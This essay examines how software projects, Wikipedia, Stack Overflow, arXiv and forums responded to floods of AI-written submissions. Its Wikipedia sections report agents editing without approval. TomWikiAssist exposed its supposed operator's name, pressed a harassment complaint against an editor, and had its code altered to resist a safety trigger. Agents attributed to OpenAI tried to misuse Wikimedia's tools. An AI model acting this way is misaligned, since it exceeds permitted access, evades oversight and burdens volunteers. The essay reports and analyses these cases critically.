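Robles and German see three risks in closing a project to outside contributions. People who need something the maintainers don't care about can no longer make it more likely to be added by writing the code, although the licence still lets them change their own copy. Maintainers may also invite people who resemble themselves, which would narrow the range of people who develop the software. And a small group with good agents can keep a project active while only one or a few people understand it, which may go unnoticed until they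 leave.

They argue that projects which close should deliberately train their successors, as a land trust plans for the land's future caretakers. They do not recommend reopening projects to everyone, since that would bring back the reviewing burden. Closing is easier for companies like OpenAI and Vercel, which can hire engineers to maintain their projects and so don't depend on patches from strangers. A volunteer project that adopts the same policy without money to hire maintainers takes a much bigger risk.

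### Are new maintainers still arriving?

DataFusion merged 9.2 changes a day from March to early June 2026, up from 7.8 a day in February and early March. Each release included work by more than 120 people. These figures predate the autumn surge, and Lamb has not said how many changes the project merged in October or November. Its maintainers were still reviewing and merging in the autumn, but the growing backlog means that a smaller share of submissions got a prompt decision.

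The foundation's records also show how many people DataFusion promoted. Committers can merge changes, and some also sit on the committee that runs the project.

| Date of report | Committers | Committee members |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 42 | 14 |
| June 2025 | 47 | 17 |
| December 2025 | 54 | 20 |
| June 2026 | 58 | 22 |

The project added four maintainers in the first half of 2026, compared with seven in the six months before, but a difference of three people may be chance. *Apache Data Lakehouse Weekly* (2026) mentions another new committer in July. A more serious problem is that people who became committers in the spring had started contributing before the flood reached the project, so their promotions don't show how someone who sent a first patch in October and found hundreds of others in the queue would fare.

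Data on newcomers elsewhere have the same limitation. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (2026) covers four years of beginners' work in 37 popular projects, but it stops in June 2025, before slop labels became common. The Apache Software Foundation publishes a monthly list of new committers across its projects. *New Committers, February 2026* (Bowen, 2026) lists 21, and *New Committers, March 2026* lists 35. With monthly swings that large, detecting a moderate decline would take years of data.

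AI may also bring in people who would otherwise never have tried to contribute. In *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026), 80% of respondents agreed that AI made them more comfortable making a first contribution, although the published percentages suggest only about 25 people answered. In the projects studied, the number of active contributors grew modestly after AI was adopted, but a few people still did most of the reviewing. Similarly, several newcomers to curl became regular contributors in 2026, while Stenberg spent extra time checking their work.

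A first-time contributor becomes a maintainer only if they learn from the work and come back. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) warns that agents may take over the easy tasks that beginners used to practise on. Organisers of unitaryHACK, an event where people contribute to quantum software, report that maintainers already spend time reviewing unverified AI submissions that they used to spend mentoring. The paper recommends that beginners work out their own approach before asking an AI for code, and that events set aside time for mentoring. Projects could test whether this helps by recording how many mentored beginners still contribute a year later, and how many have started reviewing other people's work.

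## How has Wikipedia coped with AI-written text and AI agents?

Wikipedia also relies on strangers who turn into regulars. On the English Wikipedia, an edit to most articles goes live as soon as someone saves it, and volunteers called patrollers look at it afterwards, so an edit that nobody reviews may mislead readers for years. A pull request, by contrast, changes nothing until a maintainer merges it, so a lack of review keeps its author waiting.

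There are exceptions for newcomers. The English edition requires very new accounts to submit new articles as drafts, and the German edition hides newcomers' edits from general readers until an experienced editor has looked at them.

| Contribution | Can general readers see it before review? | If nobody reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Pull request | Not in the released software | It waits |
| Edit to most English Wikipedia articles | Yes | It stays in the article |
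| Draft on the English Wikipedia | Not as an article | It waits |
| Newcomer's edit to the German Wikipedia | No | It waits |

Suppose that λ bad pages appear each day, that patrollers take n days on average to notice one, and that removing it takes another d days. The number of bad pages that readers can find at any time is then about

B = λ(n + d)

If 20 AI-written pages appear each day, patrollers notice each one after a day, and removal takes another week, readers can find about 160 at any time. If patrollers could remove each page as soon as they noticed it, readers would find about 20. Wikipedia's editors have little control over how many pages appear, so much of their response to AI has aimed to shorten the time it takes to notice and remove them.

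### Faster deletion

In 2023, volunteers on English Wikipedia founded WikiProject AI Cleanup to find poor AI-written text and repair or remove it. They also wrote a public guide to the signs of AI writing. The wider community considered banning AI that year but found a ban too harsh because some editors used chatbots productively.

Wikipedia editors can undo an edit in seconds because the software keeps every earlier version of a page, but they normally discuss an article for about a week before deleting it. One reviewer complained of being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts". In August 2025 the English edition adopted a faster deletion procedure for AI-written pages. One argument for it, quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*, was that editors had to be able to delete bogus content as quickly as people could generate it.

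The new rule, G15, lets an administrator delete a new page without discussion if it contains a chatbot's remarks to its user, references that do not exist, or nonsensical citations. According to the wording quoted in *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*, these signs "would have been removed by any reasonable human review". An administrator can therefore delete a page because nobody seems to have read it before publishing, without working out how much of it a person wrote.

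The rule reduces d to almost nothing for the worst pages but does not apply to the others. Ellia Lebleu, who founded the clean-up project, called it a "band-aid" because an AI-written article without the obvious signs could still stay up for a week while editors discussed it. Many such articles are also inaccurate. Wiki Education's programmes bring in about 19% of the English edition's new active editors. In January 2026, its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* warned these editors against pasting in chatbot text, which often cited sources that did not support it. To discover this, a patroller has to find and read the source, which can take far longer than generating the sentence, whereas software maintainers can at least run automated tests on a patch.

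### The ban on AI-written article text

English Wikipedia adopted its first guideline against AI-written articles on 24 November 2025. Its only rule was that people should not use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, "to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It did not prohibit using a chatbot to add whole paragraphs to an existing article.

On 20 March 2026, editors accepted a much broader replacement proposed by Lebleu. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models prohibits using them "to generate or rewrite article content", with two exceptions. Editors may have a model suggest changes to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia into English, under separate rules.

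The editors kept tightening the guideline after adopting it. At first it let editors use a model to suggest "refinements", which could cover a good deal of rewriting. By 27 March the wording had changed to "basic copyedits", in the version quoted by Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026).

Lebleu had doubted that the community would agree, because earlier attempts had divided it, but told 404 Media that "the mood was shifting". *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026) reprinted the remarks for Wikipedia's editors. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, the mood shifted because more and more reports to administrators concerned language models, and editors were "being overwhelmed". The pressure on reviewers thus played a part in the ban, as it did in many open source projects.

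Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an "informal social contract" under which editors put significant effort into their contributions so that others do not have to clean up after them. Software maintainers had a similar understanding with newcomers. An edit that takes a minute to write and an hour for a patroller to check breaks this contract, even if most of it is true.

The guideline provides more protection against false accusations than many software projects do. It includes a warning that some people naturally write like a language model, and it requires more than stylistic evidence before administrators punish anyone. Software maintainers sometimes closed a pull request and gave no reason except that it looked like AI. Wikipedia's caution protects human editors, but it means that a patroller who is fairly sure a text is AI-written must still check the sources or the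 account's other edits.

Software now helps Wikipedia's editors spot AI-written text. On 5 December 2025, the English edition began using an edit filter, a program that compares each edit with a set of conditions, to flag edits that may contain it. A filter for citations that may have come from a chatbot followed on 16 September 2026. Eight days later, Wikipedia's visual editor began warning people who paste text containing hidden data from the main chatbots. That warning may persuade a well-meaning newcomer to stop, but it would not affect someone who retypes the text or an agent that edits without the visual editor. Unreliable citations were still a topic when Lebleu discussed the ban in October, in IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026).

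### How much AI text gets in?

The best-known measurement predates these rules. In October 2024, researchers at Princeton University reported that AI detectors flagged about 5% of roughly 3,000 articles created on the English edition that August. They had set the detectors to wrongly flag only 1% of articles from before ChatGPT. The flagged share was lower in the German, French and Italian editions.

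The flagged share is not the true share. Let s be the true share of AI-written articles, t the chance that a detector flags one, and e the chance that it wrongly flags a human one. The share it flags is st + (1 − s)e, so

s = (f − e) / (t − e)

where f is the flagged share. With f = 0.05 and e = 0.01, a detector that catches every AI-written article implies a true share of about 4%. In that case about 29 of the 150 flags are false, or one in five. If the detector catches only half, the true share is about 8%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on t, which is hard to know because people use many models and edit the output. Pages that patrollers had already deleted would probably be missing too, which would make the figure too low.

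A flag is also weak evidence of harm. Some of the flagged articles covered innocuous subjects, and their authors may have used AI only for help with the writing. Others promoted a business or a political view. The figure is more than two years old. Since then, chatbots have spread and now write more convincingly, but the English edition has banned their text, so the share in late 2026 could be higher or lower.

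Evidence about patrollers' workload is mostly testimony. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers, reported in October 2025 that blocks connected with language models were increasing, which could mean more AI text or stricter enforcement. Miguel García, a former member of Wikimedia in Spain, had said in 2024 that AI-written articles peaked when ChatGPT came out and then levelled off as editors fought them. His account fits poorly with the complaints from the English edition a year later, although both could be accurate for their time and place. Counting G15 deletions per month and measuring how long each page had been online would show whether the procedure is keeping up.

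### TomWikiAssist

The rules on AI text were written with people and chatbots in mind, but an agent can also edit by itself. In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing articles about AI safety and forecasting and writing new ones, including one on Long Bets, a site for public wagers about the future. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes that article as competent enough to pass a casual check. But patrollers look at every new article, and on 6 March they flagged the account's writing as AI-generated.

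The account replied that it was an AI agent built with Claude. It ran on OpenClaw, like the agent that had attacked a matplotlib maintainer the month before. It added a notice to its user page saying it took responsibility for checking its own facts. An editor then posted a string that triggers a safety feature in Claude, and the agent stopped responding. Another editor blocked the account.

Blocked accounts can usually still write on their own talk page, where editors discuss an account's conduct. A few days after the block, the editor who had imposed it asked there what the agent was for. The agent answered at length and gave the full name of its supposed operator. Someone posted the string again, but it had no effect. An editor searched the agent's public code and found evidence that the operator had changed the code since the first attempt.

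The agent posted a complaint against that editor, citing Wikipedia's rules on civility and harassment, and asked uninvolved editors to file it. Administrators then took away the agent's access to the talk page. On a blog, it complained about the questioning but accepted the block: "I hadn't filed for approval, I was editing at scale, I got blocked. Fair," as Gizmodo quotes it.

As with the matplotlib attack, outsiders can't tell how much the agent did by itself. According to Gizmodo, the operator, who considered the editors' response an overreaction, said they "might have suggested" the blog post. The change to the code also shows that a person was paying attention between the two attempts. One editor argued that the answer made no practical difference, because Wikipedia would handle an agent the same way as a person pretending to be one.

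The block worked, and the articles did little harm. Most of the burden came from the conversation afterwards, when volunteers had to spend time on the agent's long replies, as maintainers do in disputes over pull requests. If the editors had removed talk-page access when they blocked the account, they would have saved that time but learned less about the agent.

### Agents that did not announce themselves

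On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. The account made AI-written edits to a range of articles and ignored warnings. It connected through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes and so harder to block by address. The account went quiet, and administrators blocked it.

The most serious case came to light in October. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia's servers, searched its records for agents it believed OpenAI had operated. As Greig reported in *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026), the foundation found edits that nobody had approved, including some that tried to use a citation tool to fetch data from other websites. Agents also tried and failed to misuse a note-taking service that the foundation hosts. The foundation found no evidence that the agents had stolen data or used its sites to coordinate.

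*Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that almost all of the agents' edits were tests and that none appeared on pages general readers would see. The agents apparently used Wikipedia as a tool for other tasks rather than to work on its articles. Patrollers concentrate on articles, so they can easily miss edits like these. The foundation's staff found the edits only by searching for them after news of similar behaviour elsewhere, and objected to how much effort the search took.

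The known cases did little damage to the encyclopedia, but they are only the ones people noticed. TomWikiAssist identified itself, and HermeneuticMind edited carelessly enough to attract warnings. These cases don't show how many agents edit slowly, cite real sources and never disclose that they are AI.

### The older rules for bots

Wikipedia already had a policy on automated editing. Since 2002 it has allowed bots, programs that edit without a person making each change, provided the community approves them and a person supervises them. On the English edition, the operator publicly describes the bot's task and experienced editors review the request. The bot usually makes a limited number of trial edits before full approval. The operator is responsible for the bot's mistakes, and an administrator can block it if it malfunctions.

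Some approved bots do a great deal of work on Wikipedia, so its objection to TomWikiAssist was not simply that a machine was editing. One of the earliest bots, rambot, turned census data into short articles about American towns, and most of the edition's articles on towns and counties began that way. ClueBot NG uses a neural network to find vandalism, which it then reverts.

GitHub also holds a person responsible for a machine account, but the owner does not need a project's permission before using the account there. Wikipedia requires bots to be approved first, so editors could block TomWikiAssist simply because it lacked approval. They did not have to settle whether its articles were good, whether it was truly autonomous, or who was behind it.

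Approval also makes a later ban more effective, because a bot's operator is normally an established editor with a reputation to lose. The operator can still use a pseudonym, which matters because Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing other editors' real names. When TomWikiAssist published its operator's supposed name, editors had to decide whether anyone had broken that rule and whether the name was correct. If the bot had been approved, editors could have relied on the operator's account and would not have needed a real name.

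The policy suits repetitive tasks better than open-ended ones. If a bot turns rows of a census table into sentences, fifty trial edits give a fair idea of the next fifty thousand. An agent that chooses its own subjects and sources can make a different kind of mistake each time, so a trial is a much weaker guide to its later edits. Reviewers could approve each article separately, but bot approval is meant to save them that work.

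Detection is another weak point. Editors had been debating agents since mid-February, in a discussion with more than 140 comments. Some argued that existing rules against "bot-like editing" already covered agents. Others replied that those rules were made for accounts that edit very fast or in great numbers, while an agent can keep to a human pace. In Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, Lebleu worried instead that an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day". An agent that edits nonstop is more disruptive than one that keeps to a human pace, but it is also easier to spot.

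### The load from crawlers

AI companies also burden Wikipedia with crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk. The crawlers take up servers, bandwidth and paid engineers' time, but they do not add to the patrollers' work, because they make no edits to review.

The bandwidth Wikimedia uses for images, video and other media rose by 50% after January 2024, largely because of bots, according to foundation staff in Petrillo and Müller's *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres near its readers, but it fetches less popular pages from a central site, which takes more resources. Bots request more of these pages because they crawl through everything, while people mostly want the same pages at the same time. heise online's *AI scrapers strain Wikipedia* reports that about two thirds of the most resource-intensive traffic came from bots. Bots made only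 about 35% of all page views, so a bot's page view was between three and four times as likely as a person's to be among the most resource-intensive.

In 2025 Wikimedia found that much of an apparent rise in human readers came from bots built to avoid detection, according to heise online's *Wikipedia*. The corrected figures showed about 8% fewer human visitors than a year earlier. The foundation attributed the drop to generative AI and social media. Fewer visitors may eventually mean fewer editors and donors, a loss like the one Koren and colleagues predict for open source.

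In May 2026, a service for searching Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts, was overloaded. Half of outside queries timed out, and six servers gave answers based on data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). Wikimedia believes OpenAI's agents sent the service hundreds of thousands of queries, and says their traffic "may have contributed" to the overload.

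The total is not enough to settle the matter. 300,000 queries would average about seven a minute over a month or more than 200 a minute over a day, and a complicated query can use far more computing power than a simple one. Other operators may also have been responsible. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026) records that on 7 May engineers blamed a pool of unnamed scrapers for load on the same service. Limiting the scrapers' requests reduced the failures, but the data kept falling further behind.

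This burden is easier to shift back to the companies that cause it. Wikimedia sells them faster, more convenient access to its data and has signed licensing deals, and the money can pay for servers. It has also asked AI companies to make their agents identifiable so that websites can decide how to treat them. Money would help patrollers less, because they are volunteers and have to understand the subject, or at least the language, of the pages they check.

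### Editions with few patrollers

The English edition's defences depend on having many patrollers. Easy reversal shortens d only after someone has noticed the problem. Suppose a small edition receives one bad page a day instead of 20, and each page goes unnoticed for a year. Even if editors delete each page as soon as they notice it, 365 bad pages will be available to readers after the first year, more than twice as many as in the earlier example with a week's delay. They would also make up a far larger share of a small encyclopedia.

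Translation makes this worse. Several editions grew quickly because bots translated articles into them, often from English. Someone who does not speak the language can now do the same with a chatbot, but cannot tell whether the result makes sense. The Greenlandic edition had very few editors who knew the language. Kenneth Wehr, who looked after it, concluded that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written nearly all of its articles, many of them with machine translation. He asked Wikimedia to close the edition, and Wikimedia's language committee agreed in 2025. Too few people could have written better articles to replace the existing ones.

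Largely dormant wikis could be convenient for AI agents to edit. Outside Wikipedia, agents made more than 15,000 edits in about two months to DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, according to Fortune (2026).

Wikipedia's language editions make their own rules, so the English ban does not apply to the others. A small edition could copy the ban and the bot policy, but would still need people to enforce them. It could also protect readers by holding back newcomers' edits until someone has reviewed them, as the German edition does. But without enough reviewers, good edits would wait as long as pull requests do in an overloaded software project.

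Automatic tools are more useful to a small edition because they don't need a patroller for every page. On 8 October 2026, Wikimedia turned on the warning about pasted chatbot text in all the other editions, two weeks after the English edition got it. The warning appears before the text is saved, so it can reduce λ even where nobody is patrolling. But people can ignore it, and it doesn't check whether a translation is good.

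## How have forums and preprint servers coped?

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, restricted AI text long before Wikipedia or most software projects did. Its moderators banned answers written with ChatGPT on 5 December 2022, five days after OpenAI released the chatbot. arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before journals have reviewed them, still accepts AI-assisted work but tightened its rules four times between October 2025 and October 2026. Both sites depend on volunteers to check what strangers submit.

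### Stack Overflow's ban on AI answers

Stack Overflow publishes answers immediately. Readers then vote them up or down, and elected volunteer moderators can delete them or suspend the people who posted them. This works if enough readers can recognise a wrong answer, but the person who asked is often the least able to. ChatGPT's answers were convincing but often wrong. The moderators banned them because "the average rate of getting correct answers from ChatGPT is too low", according to VICE's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers*.

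Stack Overflow at first called its ban on AI-generated content temporary. The later wording of its notice (Stack Overflow, 2022) covers all generative AI and everything on the site except users' own profile text. Moderators can penalise people for AI posts "even if the posts would otherwise be acceptable", so they have to decide whether an AI system wrote an answer but not whether the answer is right.

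That decision led to a strike. On 30 May 2023, an employee of the company that runs the site asked moderators to apply a "very strict standard of evidence" before suspending anyone for AI posts. According to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023), the company argued that AI detectors were inaccurate and that moderators' intuition was also inadequate. In June a group of moderators stopped work. DevClass quotes their open letter, which complained that they could no longer remove AI answers "outside of exceedingly narrow circumstances" and that the company had not properly consulted them.

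AI was only one of the issues in the dispute. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (2025), a study of the strike, also lists the company's new restrictions on access to the site's data, which volunteers had written. The two sides reached a negotiated agreement in early August.

The company had a point about suspensions, because a mistaken one punishes an innocent user. But deleting an answer by mistake does much less harm, so moderators could reasonably have deleted answers on weaker evidence than a suspension requires. One moderator also wrote that Stack Overflow's moderators had never used detectors as their main evidence. The dispute could hardly have arisen in most software projects, where reviewers also set the rules.

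### The people who stopped asking

The ban could not stop programmers from taking their questions to a chatbot instead. In early 2014, people posted more than 200,000 questions a month on Stack Overflow. *Stack Overflow in freefall* reports only 3,862 in December 2025, 78% fewer than a year earlier. Another count for that month is almost twice as high, but still far below the 2014 level. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports fewer than 50 questions a day in July 2026.

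AI did not start Stack Overflow's decline. Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* uses monthly totals from the site's official data interface to show that questions peaked long before generative AI. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* dates a slow, steady fall from about June 2020. By then the site had a reputation for unfriendly moderation, and newcomers struggled to post questions that moderators would not immediately close.

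To separate ChatGPT's effect from the older decline, economists compared Stack Overflow with forums whose users had less reason or less opportunity to switch. These were its Russian and Chinese counterparts, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and mathematics forums, because the early ChatGPT was worse at mathematics. If S is the logarithm of the number of posts on Stack Overflow and C the same for the comparison forums, the estimated effect is

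(S after − S before) − (C after − C before)

The second bracket removes any trend that all the forums share. By this measure, posting on Stack Overflow had fallen by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release. The true drop was probably larger, since some users of the comparison forums must have switched to ChatGPT too. Readers' votes on the remaining posts hardly changed.

The questions that disappeared were mostly common ones. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes research by Neha Sharma and Simin Li, who found that posts on existing topics fell by 13.4% after ChatGPT's launch. Seven months later, novel questions made up 40.9% of all posts, the highest share between 2020 and 2023. Losing a question that the site has already answered several times does little harm, and it spares a moderator from having to close it. But the number of novel questions can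 fall even as their share rises. If 40.9% of the questions in July 2026 were novel, the site received only about 590 novel questions that month.

A private conversation with a chatbot also leaves nothing for others to find, whereas an answer on Stack Overflow can help anyone who later searches for the same problem. Koren and colleagues predict a similar loss for open source. The flood of poor answers gives Stack Overflow more to moderate, but the departure of users gives it less, because they ask fewer questions. The site's main shortage may now be people with questions rather than experts' time.

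### A lighter check than peer review

Before arXiv posts a paper, volunteer moderators with the highest degree in their field decide whether it is original work of interest to researchers and belongs in the category its author chose. This check is much lighter than peer review, in which a journal or conference asks specialists to assess a paper's methods and conclusions and suggest changes. arXiv's moderators don't certify that a paper's results are correct, and they give authors no feedback.

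Bad papers are hard to remove once arXiv has announced them, because announced papers become a permanent part of the scholarly record. arXiv can mark a paper as withdrawn, but removes it only if the submitter had no legal right to license it.

Moderators who don't read papers closely have to rely on quick signs of quality. Good writing was one of the best because it suggested careful work, but AI has made it useless as a sign. Data & Society, a research institute, describes moderators who once skimmed ten to fifteen abstracts a day and now face prose that is fluent but hollow. A meaningless paper can now have polished grammar and plenty of citations, and a moderator may not notice the problem without reading it properly. Software maintainers lost a similar signal when a tidy patch stopped being evidence of effort.

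arXiv also has far more papers to check. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). Submissions roughly doubled over the first eight years and again over the next two, so average growth rose from about 10% a year to about 40%. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

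### Four new rules in a year

arXiv began with the papers that are easiest to generate. Since 31 October 2025, its computer science section has required review articles, which summarise other people's research, and position papers, which argue for a view, to pass peer review elsewhere first, as *Attention Authors* (2025) announced. Neither kind needs an experiment or a proof. The section was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and 404 Media quotes arXiv's explanation that AI had made such papers "fast and easy to write". Formally, arXiv was only enforcing older rules. The change saves its moderators work by passing the job to journals and conferences, whose reviewers are mostly volunteers too.

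The second rule is that newcomers need an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. Before 21 January 2026, an email address from a university or research institute was enough for a first submission. According to Library Learning Space (2026), Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, described the change as a response to a growing number of fraudulent submissions. An endorser should know the newcomer or look at the paper, but doesn't have to read it in detail.

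A doctoral student with a supervisor can get endorsement easily, but someone who works alone will find it much harder. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher objects that the system puts people who work alone at a structural disadvantage. According to the letter, the researcher disclosed a disability and asked for an accommodation, and arXiv replied "we cannot make exceptions". This is one person's account of a dispute, and it is hard to count how many others gave up without complaining.

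In May 2026, arXiv introduced a one-year ban for authors whose paper contains clear proof that they did not check an AI system's output. The proof could be a reference to a paper that does not exist, or a chatbot's leftover offer to make changes. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, argued that after such a lapse "we can't trust anything in the paper" (Times Higher Education, *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'*, 2026). Wikipedia's fast deletion rule is based on the same idea.

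Dietterich said that after their bans ended, authors would have to get each paper through peer review before posting it. The rule seems a little softer in practice. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv will ask this of some authors, depending on the offence, and will typically lift the requirement after three such papers.

A ban should deter researchers more than it deters newcomers on GitHub, who can open another account. Researchers need their own names on their papers, and arXiv typically holds all co-authors responsible. Some people get around this by using other people's names. Sigurðsson mentions submitters who listed an entire scientific collaboration as authors without telling its members.

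Enforcement is the weak point. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Times Higher Education that staff would have to judge every case and answer every appeal. Richardson cited a study by Zhao and colleagues, who found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted to four preprint servers in 2025 and expect thousands of affected papers on arXiv each year. If arXiv pursued only a few of these papers, authors would have little to fear. ArXiv may also lose this evidence, because authors can have software check their references before submitting. Sigurðsson says detection tools have a "short useful lifetime" for this kind of reason.

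### A limit of two papers a month

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two new submissions per calendar month and three active ones at a time. Moderators had previously set such limits case by case. Dietterich explained in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending many poor papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. As a result, other authors' papers could wait days or weeks.

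The arXiv limit is stricter than GitHub's cap, under which closing a pull request makes room for another. Rejected papers count towards arXiv's monthly total (Avasthi, 2026), so an author who submits a weak paper uses one of the two submissions allowed that month.

arXiv submissions still rose under the author cap, reaching a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4.4% more than in September, but October is a day longer, and the daily rate rose by only about 1%. Growth may have slowed, or October may have been an ordinary month. The limit has the same weakness as DataFusion's cap, since 21,076 people submitting two papers each would reach the October total.

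The limit is also easy to get around. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to every listed author, so the astrophysics blog telescoper (2026) expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting. The limit could still share moderators' time more fairly, which is its main purpose. The best evidence would be shorter waits for people who submit one paper a month, but arXiv has not published figures on waiting times.

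Avasthi, a biologist who campaigns for open science, objects to the principle of the limit. Someone using AI tools and automated laboratories may now get from a question to a result in days. Under the limit, the amount of science that enters the record depends on how much time moderators have rather than how much science people do. This is a serious problem for the few who produce three good papers a month. But unlimited submissions would not remove the shortage of moderators. Good papers would wait in the queue with bad ones unless arXiv checked less or let software do more of the checking. Boboris calls the limit a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its tools.

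### Forums where people talk

Discussion forums have no permanent record to protect, and a moderator can delete a comment in seconds. Forum members mostly need to know whether they are talking to a person.

Members of the official forum for the Python programming language debated a rule on AI-generated answers soon after ChatGPT appeared. In *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*, one participant warned that it can take expert knowledge to tell whether an AI answer is misleading. People and bots could also use such answers to earn trust on the forum and then use it to post spam. Forums of this kind give members more privileges as they take part, which made sense when taking part required some effort. Some members wanted a complete ban, and another had drafted a milder policy but held it back for more discussion.

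The clearest case of undisclosed AI accounts comes from Reddit. In its forum Change My View, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The rules prohibit undisclosed AI comments. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments there as an experiment in persuasion. Some accounts used invented personal histories, such as work as a trauma counsellor. The moderators learned of the experiment afterwards, from the researchers.

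The researchers reviewed the comments before posting them, so the agents were not acting alone. But the forum's members had even less evidence to judge by than a software maintainer does, because a maintainer can run a patch to see whether it works, while nobody can test a stranger's story about their job. People had already argued with the comments by the time they were deleted.

### Does checking first lead to closing?

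The cases in the table do not split neatly, with institutions that check contributions before publication protecting their quality by restricting submissions and those that check afterwards staying open and getting worse.

| Institution | Scarce resource | When people check | Undoing a bad contribution | Identity | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects | Maintainers' time | Before merging | Easy in the code, harder once users have installed it | Weak for newcomers | Limits on pull requests, AI rules, some closures |
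| English Wikipedia | Patrollers' time | Mostly after publication | Easy once someone notices | Weak, except for approved bots | Faster deletion, ban on AI-written text |
| Stack Overflow | Experts' time, later people with questions | After publication | Easy once someone notices | Weak at first, then a reputation score | Ban on AI-written posts |
| arXiv | Moderators' time | Before publication, but lightly | Hard, because papers stay on record | Fairly strong, with named authors and endorsers | Endorsement, suspensions, monthly limit |
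| Change My View | Trust between members | After publication | Easy to delete, but people have already read it | Weak | Ban on undisclosed AI |

The first half of the idea holds up fairly well. Software projects and arXiv both have a queue, in which every extra submission delays the others, and both have limited who can submit or how often. Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, where most contributions never wait in a queue, banned a kind of text instead of limiting the number of posts. But "closing" is too strong a word for most of these changes, since most popular software projects have no AI policy at all, and arXiv took in more papers than ever in the month it introduced its limit.

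The second half is weaker. Stack Overflow publishes posts before checking them, yet readers' votes suggest that its posts were about as good after ChatGPT's release as before. This is only moderate evidence, because the ban was in force at the time and voters may have missed convincing mistakes. arXiv checks papers before publishing them, yet some still appear with invented references. Even thousands of such papers a year would be no more than a few per cent of its submissions, but they got past a moderator. How closely someone reads a contribution probably matters more than when they read it. A merged patch has usually passed automated tests and review by someone who knows the code, whereas a moderator may have only glanced at an arXiv paper.

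Stack Overflow fits the idea worst. It checks posts after publication, yet it was turning newcomers away by closing their questions years before ChatGPT. People then nearly stopped asking questions there, and the site was not overwhelmed by bad answers. Wikipedia also partly restricts newcomers, since new accounts on the English edition must submit articles as drafts.

Whether contributors can be identified may explain some choices better than the timing of checks. arXiv can threaten a researcher with a one-year ban because the researcher is identifiable and has a reputation to lose. A Reddit moderator or software maintainer can't make that threat to a new account, and can only judge the contribution or limit what new accounts may do. But five cases are too few to settle this, and they aren't independent. For example, Stack Overflow's ban was one of the first things members of the Python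 forum looked at when they discussed what to do about AI answers.
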